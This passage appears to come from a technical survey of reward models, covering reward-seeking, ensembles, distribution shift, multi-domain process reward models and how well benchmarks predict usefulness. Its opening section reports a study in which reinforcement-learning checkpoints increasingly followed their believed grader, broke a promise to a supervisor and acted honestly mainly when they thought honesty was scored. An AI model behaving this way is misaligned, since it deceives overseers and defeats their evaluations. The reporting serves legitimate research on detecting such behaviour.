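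Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for an early form of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model is hard to identify in normal use because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

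The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

gap = rate(grader wants it, users don't) − rate(users want it, grader doesn't)

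If one copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 points towards the grader's preference. Changing only what the copies believe about the grader would not be enough, because a helpful model might infer that users share the grader's preference.

They applied this to four checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run behind OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

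The effect also reached honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite views on whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished (%) | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty (%) |
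|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model valued keeping its word.

The team tested several other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints remember the documents better, and found that none accounted for it. In tests on models trained to please a known party, the method identified the right party most of the time, although it often failed for the model trained to please users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a related test on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Training it to cheat for reward raised its average gap from 33 to 86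 points on one coding style. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The checkpoints come from a single training run and are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents also described an automatic code grader, so the result applies to verifiable rewards as well as learned ones. This problem differs from over-crediting. A perfectly accurate scorer would give a reward-seeking policy no errors to exploit, but the policy could still behave differently when its output appeared not to be scored.

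### How well the defences work

An ensemble scores each solution with several reward models and takes the average or the lowest score. If four models give an overrated solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.7 and the minimum is 0.2, so with the minimum, one low score can be enough to reject it. But the minimum can also reject a good solution because one model scored it too low, and neither rule helps when all the models make the same error. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles from 2023 and 2024. Both found that ensembles reduce over-optimization, and the title of one adds that they "do not eliminate reward hacking". Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs that fail in different ways. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so it would probably have given a low score to the empty sentence that the Qwen PRM scored highly, but they did not test this.

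Yu, Wu and Block's uncertainty penalty on unfamiliar text reduced the decline in best-of-N, but they did not train a policy with it. The KL penalty is a cruder version because it penalizes any move away from the starting policy. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, it worked like early stopping. The policy ended up at a safer point on the same curve, but its gold score was no better at a given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

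Training on contrived errors has had the clearest success, but against a narrow target. To make Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to the 160,000 examples used to train Su and colleagues' grader. Master-RM almost never accepted the ten test inputs, even though none were among the fragments, and its agreement with human graders stayed high at 0.90. But all ten lacked substance, like the training fragments, so the test doesn't show whether Master-RM would catch a wrong step in the middle of a fluent solution. PRISM uses contrived steps to target that harder case, and its gains were much smaller.

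Retraining the scorer on the policy's latest output, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, addresses the cause more directly, because it brings the new text into the training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If developers use *k* scorers in turn, each guiding the policy over an equal distance of *d*/*k*, the gains add up to:

*k* × (*d*/*k*)[α − β log(*d*/*k*)] = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

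Using *k* scorers in succession adds β*d* log *k* to the gain from a single scorer. Going from one scorer to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the first few replacements help most. The estimate assumes that every new scorer has the same α and β and that the distances add up, and the team did not test it. Retraining also needs new labels each time, which are very easy to get when an answer key exists, as in PRIME, but hard to get for proofs and open-ended work.

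Retraining may be less effective against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that when developers train against a bad behaviour, a reward-seeking model may learn only that the new grader penalises that behaviour. The model would then behave better wherever it expects that grader to be scoring it, and developers would be measuring its behaviour in those same situations.

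## Performance on unfamiliar problems, subjects and writing styles

Developers often use a reward model on problems and solutions unlike those it was trained on. Training a policy against the reward model creates this mismatch, but it can also exist from the start. Liu and colleagues distinguish three forms of distribution shift. Suppose a PRM has learned from Llama's solutions to equations such as 2(*x* + 3) = 14. A response shift occurs when the PRM scores solutions to the same equations from another model, such as Qwen, which tends to write more steps with less structure than Llama. A question shift occurs when the equations become harder or their wording changes. A domain shift occurs when the PRM scores a legal argument.

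### Writing style

The most direct measurements come from summarisation, not reasoning. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, had a small OpenAssistant reward model choose the better of two English summaries. They then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy:

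| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Guessing would score 50%, so translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing, while translating the prompts removed about 9%. Some of the loss may come from translation errors that changed which summary was better.

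In a separate test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed only a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident about text that was only slightly unusual. Replacing the prompts with random words hurt accuracy less than they expected, which suggests that the model scored the summaries largely without using the source text. This would be a serious fault in a reasoning scorer, but not all of them have it. For example, the Qwen PRM's score fell sharply when Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question.

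A reward model's raw scores provide a weak warning of unfamiliar text. LeVine and colleagues combined the scores of the two summaries, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, into an "energy":

*E* = −log(e<sup>*f*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*f*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

The energy is high when both scores are low. It distinguished a pair of translated summaries from an ordinary pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

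Some types of reward model generalize less well to new text than others. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces, which use the same log-probability ratio as ImplicitPRM. They trained both types on the same preference data, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the ordinary model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%. The implicit models also did worse when Lin and colleagues changed only the source of the responses or only the prompts.

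ImplicitPRM may share this weakness, but it learns from answer labels with a different loss, and Lin and colleagues tested chat, instruction following and summarisation, not reasoning.

Reward models can also do well on unfamiliar text for the wrong reasons. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested LLaMA reward models on 69 distribution shifts and found that they did remarkably well on the most extreme ones, partly because they preferred predictable (low-perplexity) text. That preference helps when the better answer is also the more predictable one, but not when a correct solution uses unusual notation. The models also often chose wrongly when the prompt offered "$100" for an incorrect answer.

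### Harder problems

Scorers become less accurate as problems get harder. In the Qwen team's comparison, every PRM was worse at finding errors in solutions to olympiad problems than in solutions to grade-school ones, whatever the source of its labels.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that reward models trained only on easy problems can help with hard ones. They trained both policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset, which grades problems by difficulty from 1 to 5. When the policies attempted all five levels, weighted voting beat majority voting, and its lead was larger on levels 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues put the gain on hard problems at 8–10%. The result was similar in programming, where a 34-billion-parameter policy solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with one greedy attempt and 10.7% when an ORM trained on introductory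 problems chose among 16 attempts.

These results are compatible because a scorer can be less accurate on hard problems and still have more opportunity to change the answer. Suppose that on an easy problem 60% of a policy's solutions give the right answer and 20% give the most common wrong one. Majority voting already succeeds, so even a perfect scorer adds nothing. On a hard problem the shares might be 25% and 35%, so majority voting fails. If a mediocre scorer gives right solutions 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, the weighted totals are 0.15 and 0.14, and the right answer narrowly wins.

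Reinforcement learning transferred less well. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter policies on 500 MATH problems. Iterative DPO repeats DPO on newly sampled solutions:

| Training | Levels 1–3 (%) | Levels 4–5 (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO, answer checks, easy problems | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO, PRM and easy answers, all problems | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
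| Iterative DPO, PRM and easy answers, easy problems | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO, PRM and easy answers, all problems | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that 34.0% is higher than the 31.4% from supervised fine-tuning on all five levels. But almost all of the improvement came on easy problems. The rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5 is about three problems, and adding hard problems to iterative DPO, with only the PRM to score the solutions, made the policy worse on hard problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a scorer trained on easy problems can select answers to harder ones, but weak evidence that it can train a policy to solve them.

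### From mathematics to other subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, measured how far mathematical PRMs carry over to other subjects. They took up to 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro and had Llama 3.1 8B write solutions. The table shows how many points each PRM added to a majority vote when its scores weighted the votes of 16 solutions:

| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen's PRM |
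|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The PRMs helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions contain calculations. They helped little in other subjects, where most gains were fewer than one more correct answer per 150 questions.

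Zeng and colleagues broadened the training data by collecting 84,098 solutions to other MMLU-Pro questions and having Llama 3.1 70B find the first bad step in each. They used this data to fine-tune a PRM already trained on PRM800K. The resulting model, VersaPRM, beat the mathematical PRMs in every subject. In law, it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen's PRM.

The variety of subjects helped, not just practice with MMLU-Pro's format. A version trained on a random sample of the new data did better than one trained on an equal amount of mathematics, even slightly so at mathematics. The base model also mattered, since a version built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than the Llama version. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge.

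The labels were imperfect and depended on known answers. When the team checked solutions to 30 questions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the "all correct" labels and 70% of the "contains an error" labels. Agreement with the "all correct" labels fell to 7% when they removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labelling prompt. The method would therefore be hard to apply to subjects without answer keys. VersaPRM's test questions also came from the same benchmark and subjects as its training questions, so its results do not show how well it would perform in a subject it was not trained on.

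### Comparing four types of scorer

VersaPRM is a discriminative PRM, so its success does not show whether step scores are the best choice outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tested this by training discriminative and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs on the same base models.

They used the human step labels in PRM800K for mathematics, and VersaPRM's training data, whose step labels were written by a model, for the wider comparison. To train the generative scorers, they had QwQ-32B write checks of the solutions. They kept a check for the ORM if its verdict matched the answer label, and for the PRM only if its verdict on every step, up to the first error, matched the step labels. This left 171,780 checks for the ORM and 94,156 for the PRM. At test time, each generative scorer averaged the results of ten assessments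 of each solution in the wider comparison.

In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier work. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and both generative models beat the discriminative ones. The generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. The generative ORM did best overall, the two discriminative models were about equal, and the generative PRM came last. This order was the same with three base models. The main comparison used solutions from five policies, so the result does not depend on one policy's writing style. The generative ORM also led on GPQA-Diamond.

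The generative PRM did better on medical and legal exams, where both generative models clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions from one policy and roughly tied with it on solutions from another. Lee and colleagues link the generative models' advantage to needing less data. When they trained each model on only one MMLU-Pro subject, the discriminative models became much worse at choosing answers, while the generative ones lost little and sometimes improved.

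The generative ORM led, but it took about 114 times as long per solution as either discriminative model (0.0571 seconds compared with 0.0005). Lee and colleagues compared the scorers on equal numbers of solutions, so the ranking does not show which is best for a fixed compute budget. They recommend a discriminative model when time or compute is tightly limited.

### Why step scores lose their advantage

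Lee and colleagues' first explanation is that a PRM has more chances to reject a long solution by mistake. Their discriminative PRM scores a solution by its lowest step score, so one mistakenly low score can make it reject a correct solution. If the PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects 10% of correct five-step solutions and 55% of correct 40-step solutions.

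They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a limit that does not depend on length. The proof assumes that a PRM's average error per step does not shrink as solutions get longer, and that an ORM's error stays bounded. The proof therefore shows how length could cause the problem, but not that real scorers behave this way.

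The measurements support the explanation more strongly for the generative PRM than for the discriminative one. Across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM and −0.06 for the discriminative PRM. It was +0.40 for the generative ORM and +0.32 for the discriminative ORM. With only 14 subjects, chance could easily produce any of these correlations except the −0.61.

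The second problem is that a PRM trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong may reject a solution that corrects itself. In the mathematics data, 15.3% of solutions had a wrong step but a right answer, and PRMs did especially badly on these. The ORMs did better. They used the earlier steps as well as the last line, since their performance fell sharply when the team replaced those steps with steps from other solutions.

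However, this category includes both solutions that really recover from a mistake and solutions that reach the right answer by luck. The three-line algebra solution would belong to it, and a PRM would be right to reject that solution's reasoning. Some of the PRMs' apparent failures may therefore be correct judgements that are scored as errors because only the final answer is checked.

The third explanation is errors in the labels. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's step labels at random, the discriminative PRM became much less accurate, while the generative one lost little accuracy. Labels written by a model probably contain more errors than human ones, which could explain why the discriminative PRM lost its lead outside mathematics.

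The filter on training checks seems to hurt the generative PRM more than the generative ORM. A check of a long solution has more chances to disagree with a label, so the filter removes many long solutions from the training set. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch in length between training and test solutions with the Wasserstein distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.20 before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.53 for the generative ORM's data and 3.08 for the generative PRM's. Subjects with a larger mismatch tended to show smaller gains, with a correlation of −0.63.

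Correcting the labels with Gemini 2.0 Flash and loosening the filter each kept more checks, but neither reduced the mismatch much or improved the PRM. The length explanation is plausible, but no experiment has yet removed the mismatch to test whether the PRM then improves. All four scorers were trained by supervised fine-tuning, so judges trained by reinforcement learning might rank differently.

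### Finding errors in science and logic

Choosing an answer does not require a scorer to know where a solution goes wrong. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested that ability on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, in which human annotators had marked the first wrong step. The table compares F1 scores on these problems with those on ProcessBench, the mathematical equivalent:

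| Scorer | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 73.5 | 26.5 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 33.6 | 40.8 |
| VersaPRM 8B | 51.5 | 34.1 | 44.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | 75.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.5, long reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, long reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 56.5 |

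Every model did worse outside mathematics, with the largest drop for the specialised mathematical PRMs. Solution length is probably also a cause, because the first error is harder to locate in a longer solution. Solutions average 13.7 steps in LSR-Ben and 7.1 in ProcessBench.

Multi-subject training brought uneven gains. VersaPRM beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM in six of the nine fields, including biology, but did worse in physics, chemistry and deductive logic. Qwen3-8B, a general model the same size as VersaPRM, had a higher average without training as a PRM, though it is also newer.

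The scorers' mistakes suggest that PRMs often lack knowledge of the subject. A scorer can detect that 2*x* = 8 does not follow from 2*x* + 3 = 14 by reading the two lines, but detecting a false claim about an enzyme requires knowledge of the enzyme. When the first error was a false claim about the subject, the four best PRMs missed it 67% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the four best general models. VersaPRM missed 70% of these errors, so training on more subjects had not solved the problem. The general models were more likely to flag a sound step before the real error, which they did in 29% of faulty solutions, compared with 23% for the PRMs.

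A newer 4-billion-parameter PRM, from *GPRM* (2026), also did worse on difficult science. On tests with checkable answers, it scored 0.71 in mathematics, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro, 0.65 in programming and 0.58 on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Athene-RM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 0.79, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.59 on the same tests. Its lead was 0.08 in mathematics but only 0.01 on GPQA, so size alone did not make up for the difficulty of the questions.

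### Scoring an agent's actions

An agent's action is harder to judge than a line of algebra because its value depends on what happens next. Clicking a link may be sensible but lead to a dead page. Liu and colleagues describe AgentPRM, which scores each action by the progress it makes towards the goal and by its relation to the agent's other actions.

There is much less evidence on transfer between agent tasks than on transfer within mathematics. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which Xia and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on agent-task data and used them to guide a policy's search. The policy then did better on tasks that were not in the training data. This shows some transfer between agent tasks, but not that a PRM trained on mathematics can evaluate an agent.

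Most developers seem to build scorers for a particular setting. Zheng and colleagues list Web-Shepherd, for web navigation, and GUI-Shepherd, for operating graphical interfaces. Both use training data that combines human judgement with automatic labelling.

### Supplying the criteria with the task

Liu and colleagues point out that adding training data mostly helps with the shifts its designers anticipated. An alternative is to give the reward model criteria at scoring time. One model they describe takes principles written by a person as input and can adapt to a new task without retraining, whereas DeepSeek-GRM generates its own principles.

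In RubricBench, experts' rubrics improved the judges' choices far more than rubrics the judges wrote themselves. RubricBench did not test transfer to new subjects directly, but the pattern fits the results on knowledge errors. An expert's rubric can give a scorer facts and standards that it lacks and so could not include in a rubric of its own.

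## Whether test scores predict usefulness

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public test, because training a policy against every candidate would take too much compute. The score is useful only if models that do well on the test also pick better answers or train better policies. Test scores do predict how well a model picks answers, but only loosely, and they are even weaker predictors of how well it works in reinforcement learning.

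### What the main tests measure

*RewardBench* (2024) gives a reward model a prompt and two responses, and counts how often the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares one right response with three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing score to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The format alone could explain much of that drop. A model that wins each comparison 90% of the time would win all three 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

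The new test has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions from real users. Many other tests reuse prompts from the benchmarks that later measure the policy, which can make them look more predictive than they are.

Questions with several right answers have their own scoring rule. If the task is to name a prime number below 10, the model should score 2, 3, 5 and 7 above 9. It gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. For example, if the right answers score between 0.7 and 0.8 and the wrong one scores 0.4, the model earns the extra credit because the gap is 0.3 and the spread is 0.1.

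The overall score is the plain average of the six areas, so it can hide the part that matters for reasoning:

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit 72B | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth, but it led in mathematics by a wide margin. All four date from 2025, and newer models may well score higher.

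The usual test for PRMs is finding the first wrong step in a solution. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from 12 open models. They kept a solution only if three experts agreed on where the first error was, and they consulted at most five experts on each. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement, so the test leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge.

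A PRM outputs scores, so testing whether it can find the first error requires a rule for turning scores into a prediction. Gan and colleagues use the first step scoring below 0.5 as the predicted error. Suppose a PRM gives the three lines of the faulty algebra 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The error starts in line one, but this rule picks line two, so the PRM gets no credit. With a threshold of 0.7, it would be right. Best-of-N uses no threshold, so changing the threshold can change a PRM's test score without changing which answers it selects.

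In the Qwen team's comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted as a judge, had the highest ProcessBench score at 87.9, while the team's own 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3. Discriminative PRMs have improved slowly since then, and the Qwen PRM from January 2025 still came first in Gan and colleagues' September 2026 comparison.

*PRMBench* (2025) sorts errors into three types: simplicity (redundant or circular steps), soundness (false or inconsistent steps) and sensitivity (missing conditions and misleading details). Unlike a single F1 score, this breakdown shows which kinds of error a PRM tends to miss.

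### Test rank and the choice of answers

A reward model's accuracy on pairs can fail to predict its success at best-of-N, because pair accuracy averages over the whole ranking, while best-of-N depends only on which solution ranks first. Suppose a policy writes 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to a problem. If a scorer ranks one wrong solution first, then all the right ones, then the remaining wrong ones, it orders 98% of the right–wrong pairs correctly, but best-of-100 fails. If another scorer ranks one right solution first and orders the rest at random, it gets only about 51% of the pairs right, but best-of-100 succeeds.

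Researchers usually measure the link between test scores and usefulness with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared RewardBench and its own test, also called RMB, with best-of-N performance. According to Liu and colleagues, the correlations ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 for RewardBench and from 0 to 0.7 for RMB. RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios and includes items in which the model must pick the best of several responses, which is closer to the intended use. Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation with best-of-N performance for RewardBench 2. The teams that built RMB and RewardBench 2 measured these correlations themselves, so an independent check would be useful.

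For PRMs, Liu and colleagues put the correlation between ProcessBench and best-of-N in the Qwen team's results at about 0.52. They then ran an experiment of their own on MATH-500. Six PRMs chose among eight solutions, guided Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and guided beam search, each with two policies, a Mistral model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives ProcessBench's score on its MATH problems and then accuracy in each use:

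| PRM | ProcessBench | Best-of-8: Mistral | Best-of-8: Qwen | MCTS: Mistral | MCTS: Qwen | Beam: Mistral | Beam: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 23.4 | 40.0 | 79.2 | 41.0 | 77.6 | 41.2 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 42.4 | 77.2 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 43.2 | 79.8 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 45.9 | 48.0 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 81.8 | 51.0 | 80.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 47.2 | 49.6 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 82.2 |
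| Qwen, trained on PRM800K | 66.5 | 44.2 | 81.0 | 49.6 | 82.2 | 47.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 77.1 | 48.0 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 81.2 |

The larger Skywork PRM came first in four of the six uses, although its ProcessBench score was 30 points below the best. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should test a PRM directly in the use they have in mind.

That advice is sound, but the table supports ProcessBench more strongly than the headline result suggests. The rank correlations are 0.54 to 0.78 with the Mistral policy and 0.83 to 0.89 with the Qwen policy. The two PRMs with the lowest ProcessBench scores were also the worst two in every use, although the scores did not identify the best PRM.

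The sample is also small. With only six PRMs, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only two of the six correlations do. Four of the PRMs were built on the same family of base models, so they are not fully independent. Some of the leads are tiny. For example, Skywork's one-point lead over Qwen's PRM in beam search with the Qwen policy is five problems out of 500.

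The policy had the clearest effect on which PRM did better. The Skywork PRM beat Qwen's in all three uses when the policy was Mistral, but lost in two of the three when the policy was Qwen's. No single ranking of PRMs could have predicted both results. Developers choosing a PRM therefore have to test the candidates on the intended policy's solutions, at the intended number of samples. JETTS, the benchmark that tests judges in use, does this for a fixed set of policies.

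### Why an accurate scorer can train slowly

In reinforcement learning, both the order of the scores and the size of the differences between them matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences with reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt.

Take a policy that writes four solutions to a problem with equal probability, where the first is the best and the fourth the worst:

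| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 | Solution 4 | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Scorer B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 of 6 | 0.125 |

Scorer A ranks the solutions perfectly and B makes two mistakes, but B trains the policy faster. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per response, the update to each number is proportional to the response's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For the best solution, that product is 0.25 × 0.015 = 0.00375 with A and 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 with B, twenty times as much. Training with B quickly makes the two good solutions more likely and the two bad ones less likely, while training with A barely changes their probabilities.

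Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to:

(average reward variance)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The variance of B is 1,000 times that of A, so the minimum training time is ten times as long with A as with B. The result gives only a lower limit on training time, so training with B could still be slow for other reasons.

The team put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if its scores differ widely only on responses the policy almost never writes. For example, Scorer A might give gibberish 0 and a textbook proof 1, and it would then do very well on a test that contained both.

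To check the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on general instructions, with an existing reward model standing in for human judgement. They trained several scorers on this stand-in's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. They also made a scorer that kept the stand-in's order exactly but squeezed its scores together:

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other responses (%) |
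|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained half on the policy's responses | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| The stand-in itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed scorer improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained scorers did better than the stand-in, although the stand-in was also the measure of success. After one pass, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses, which is what public tests usually measure. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

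These correlations come from about half a dozen scorers, including one the team built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is not a general rule. The less accurate scorers also lost their advantage with longer training, because their gains in quality levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

Squeezed scores may be less of a problem for reasoning models, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In the example, that would give Scorer A's best solution an advantage of 1.34 and Scorer B's 0.85, so A would no longer be at a disadvantage. But the division would also magnify any random error in A's scores. Razin and colleagues tested the squeezed scorer with a different algorithm, RLOO, so their experiment does not show how it would perform under GRPO.

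Rewards from answer checks can also have low variance, and the extreme case is a GRPO group in which every reward is equal. If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a 1-or-0 reward has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.02 when it succeeds 2% of the time.

The best reward model for training depends on the policy, because the variance of the rewards does too. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ran from 65.4 to 90.9, and found that the one that improved quality most differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance, and training with it increased the reward it assigned the most, but quality did not rise to match because the reward model was too inaccurate. Malik and colleagues also found that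 policies could do much worse when the reward model came from a different line of base models, so they warn against simply choosing the top model on their own leaderboard.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite two of them. Chen and colleagues found that a moderately accurate reward model sometimes trained a better policy than a more accurate one, and Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of very different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Most of this work concerns general instructions, where quality is harder to measure than in mathematics.

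None of this applies to best-of-N. It uses only the order of the scores, so Scorer A would be ideal for it.

### What best-of-N misses in a PRM

If static tests predict usefulness imperfectly, an alternative is to measure best-of-N accuracy directly. This is the right test for an ORM that will pick answers, but it can give a PRM a high score for the wrong skill because it checks only the final answer.

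Zhang and colleagues, who built the Qwen PRMs, had people check solutions with right answers and found that many contained wrong steps, especially on harder problems. In ProcessBench, which shares several authors with that study, experts found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These solutions came from open models of 2024, and stronger models may make fewer such errors.

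The three-line algebra is one of these solutions. A PRM that approves it gets full credit in best-of-N, because 4 is the right answer. Rejecting it gains the PRM nothing, and the PRM loses credit if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs located the error in ProcessBench solutions that had right answers. The last column shows average best-of-8 accuracy on seven tests, with solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

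| PRM | Errors found, MATH (%) | Errors found, OlympiadBench (%) | Errors found, Omni-MATH (%) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 12.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 64.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 26.6 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen, trained on PRM800K | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 72B | 76.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 69.3 |

The PRM trained on PRM800K found about twice as many of these errors as Skywork's PRM did, yet their best-of-8 scores differed by only 0.1 points. The first three PRMs scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2%. Even perfect selection among the eight answers would have reached only 74.7%, so the test leaves little room to tell good PRMs apart.

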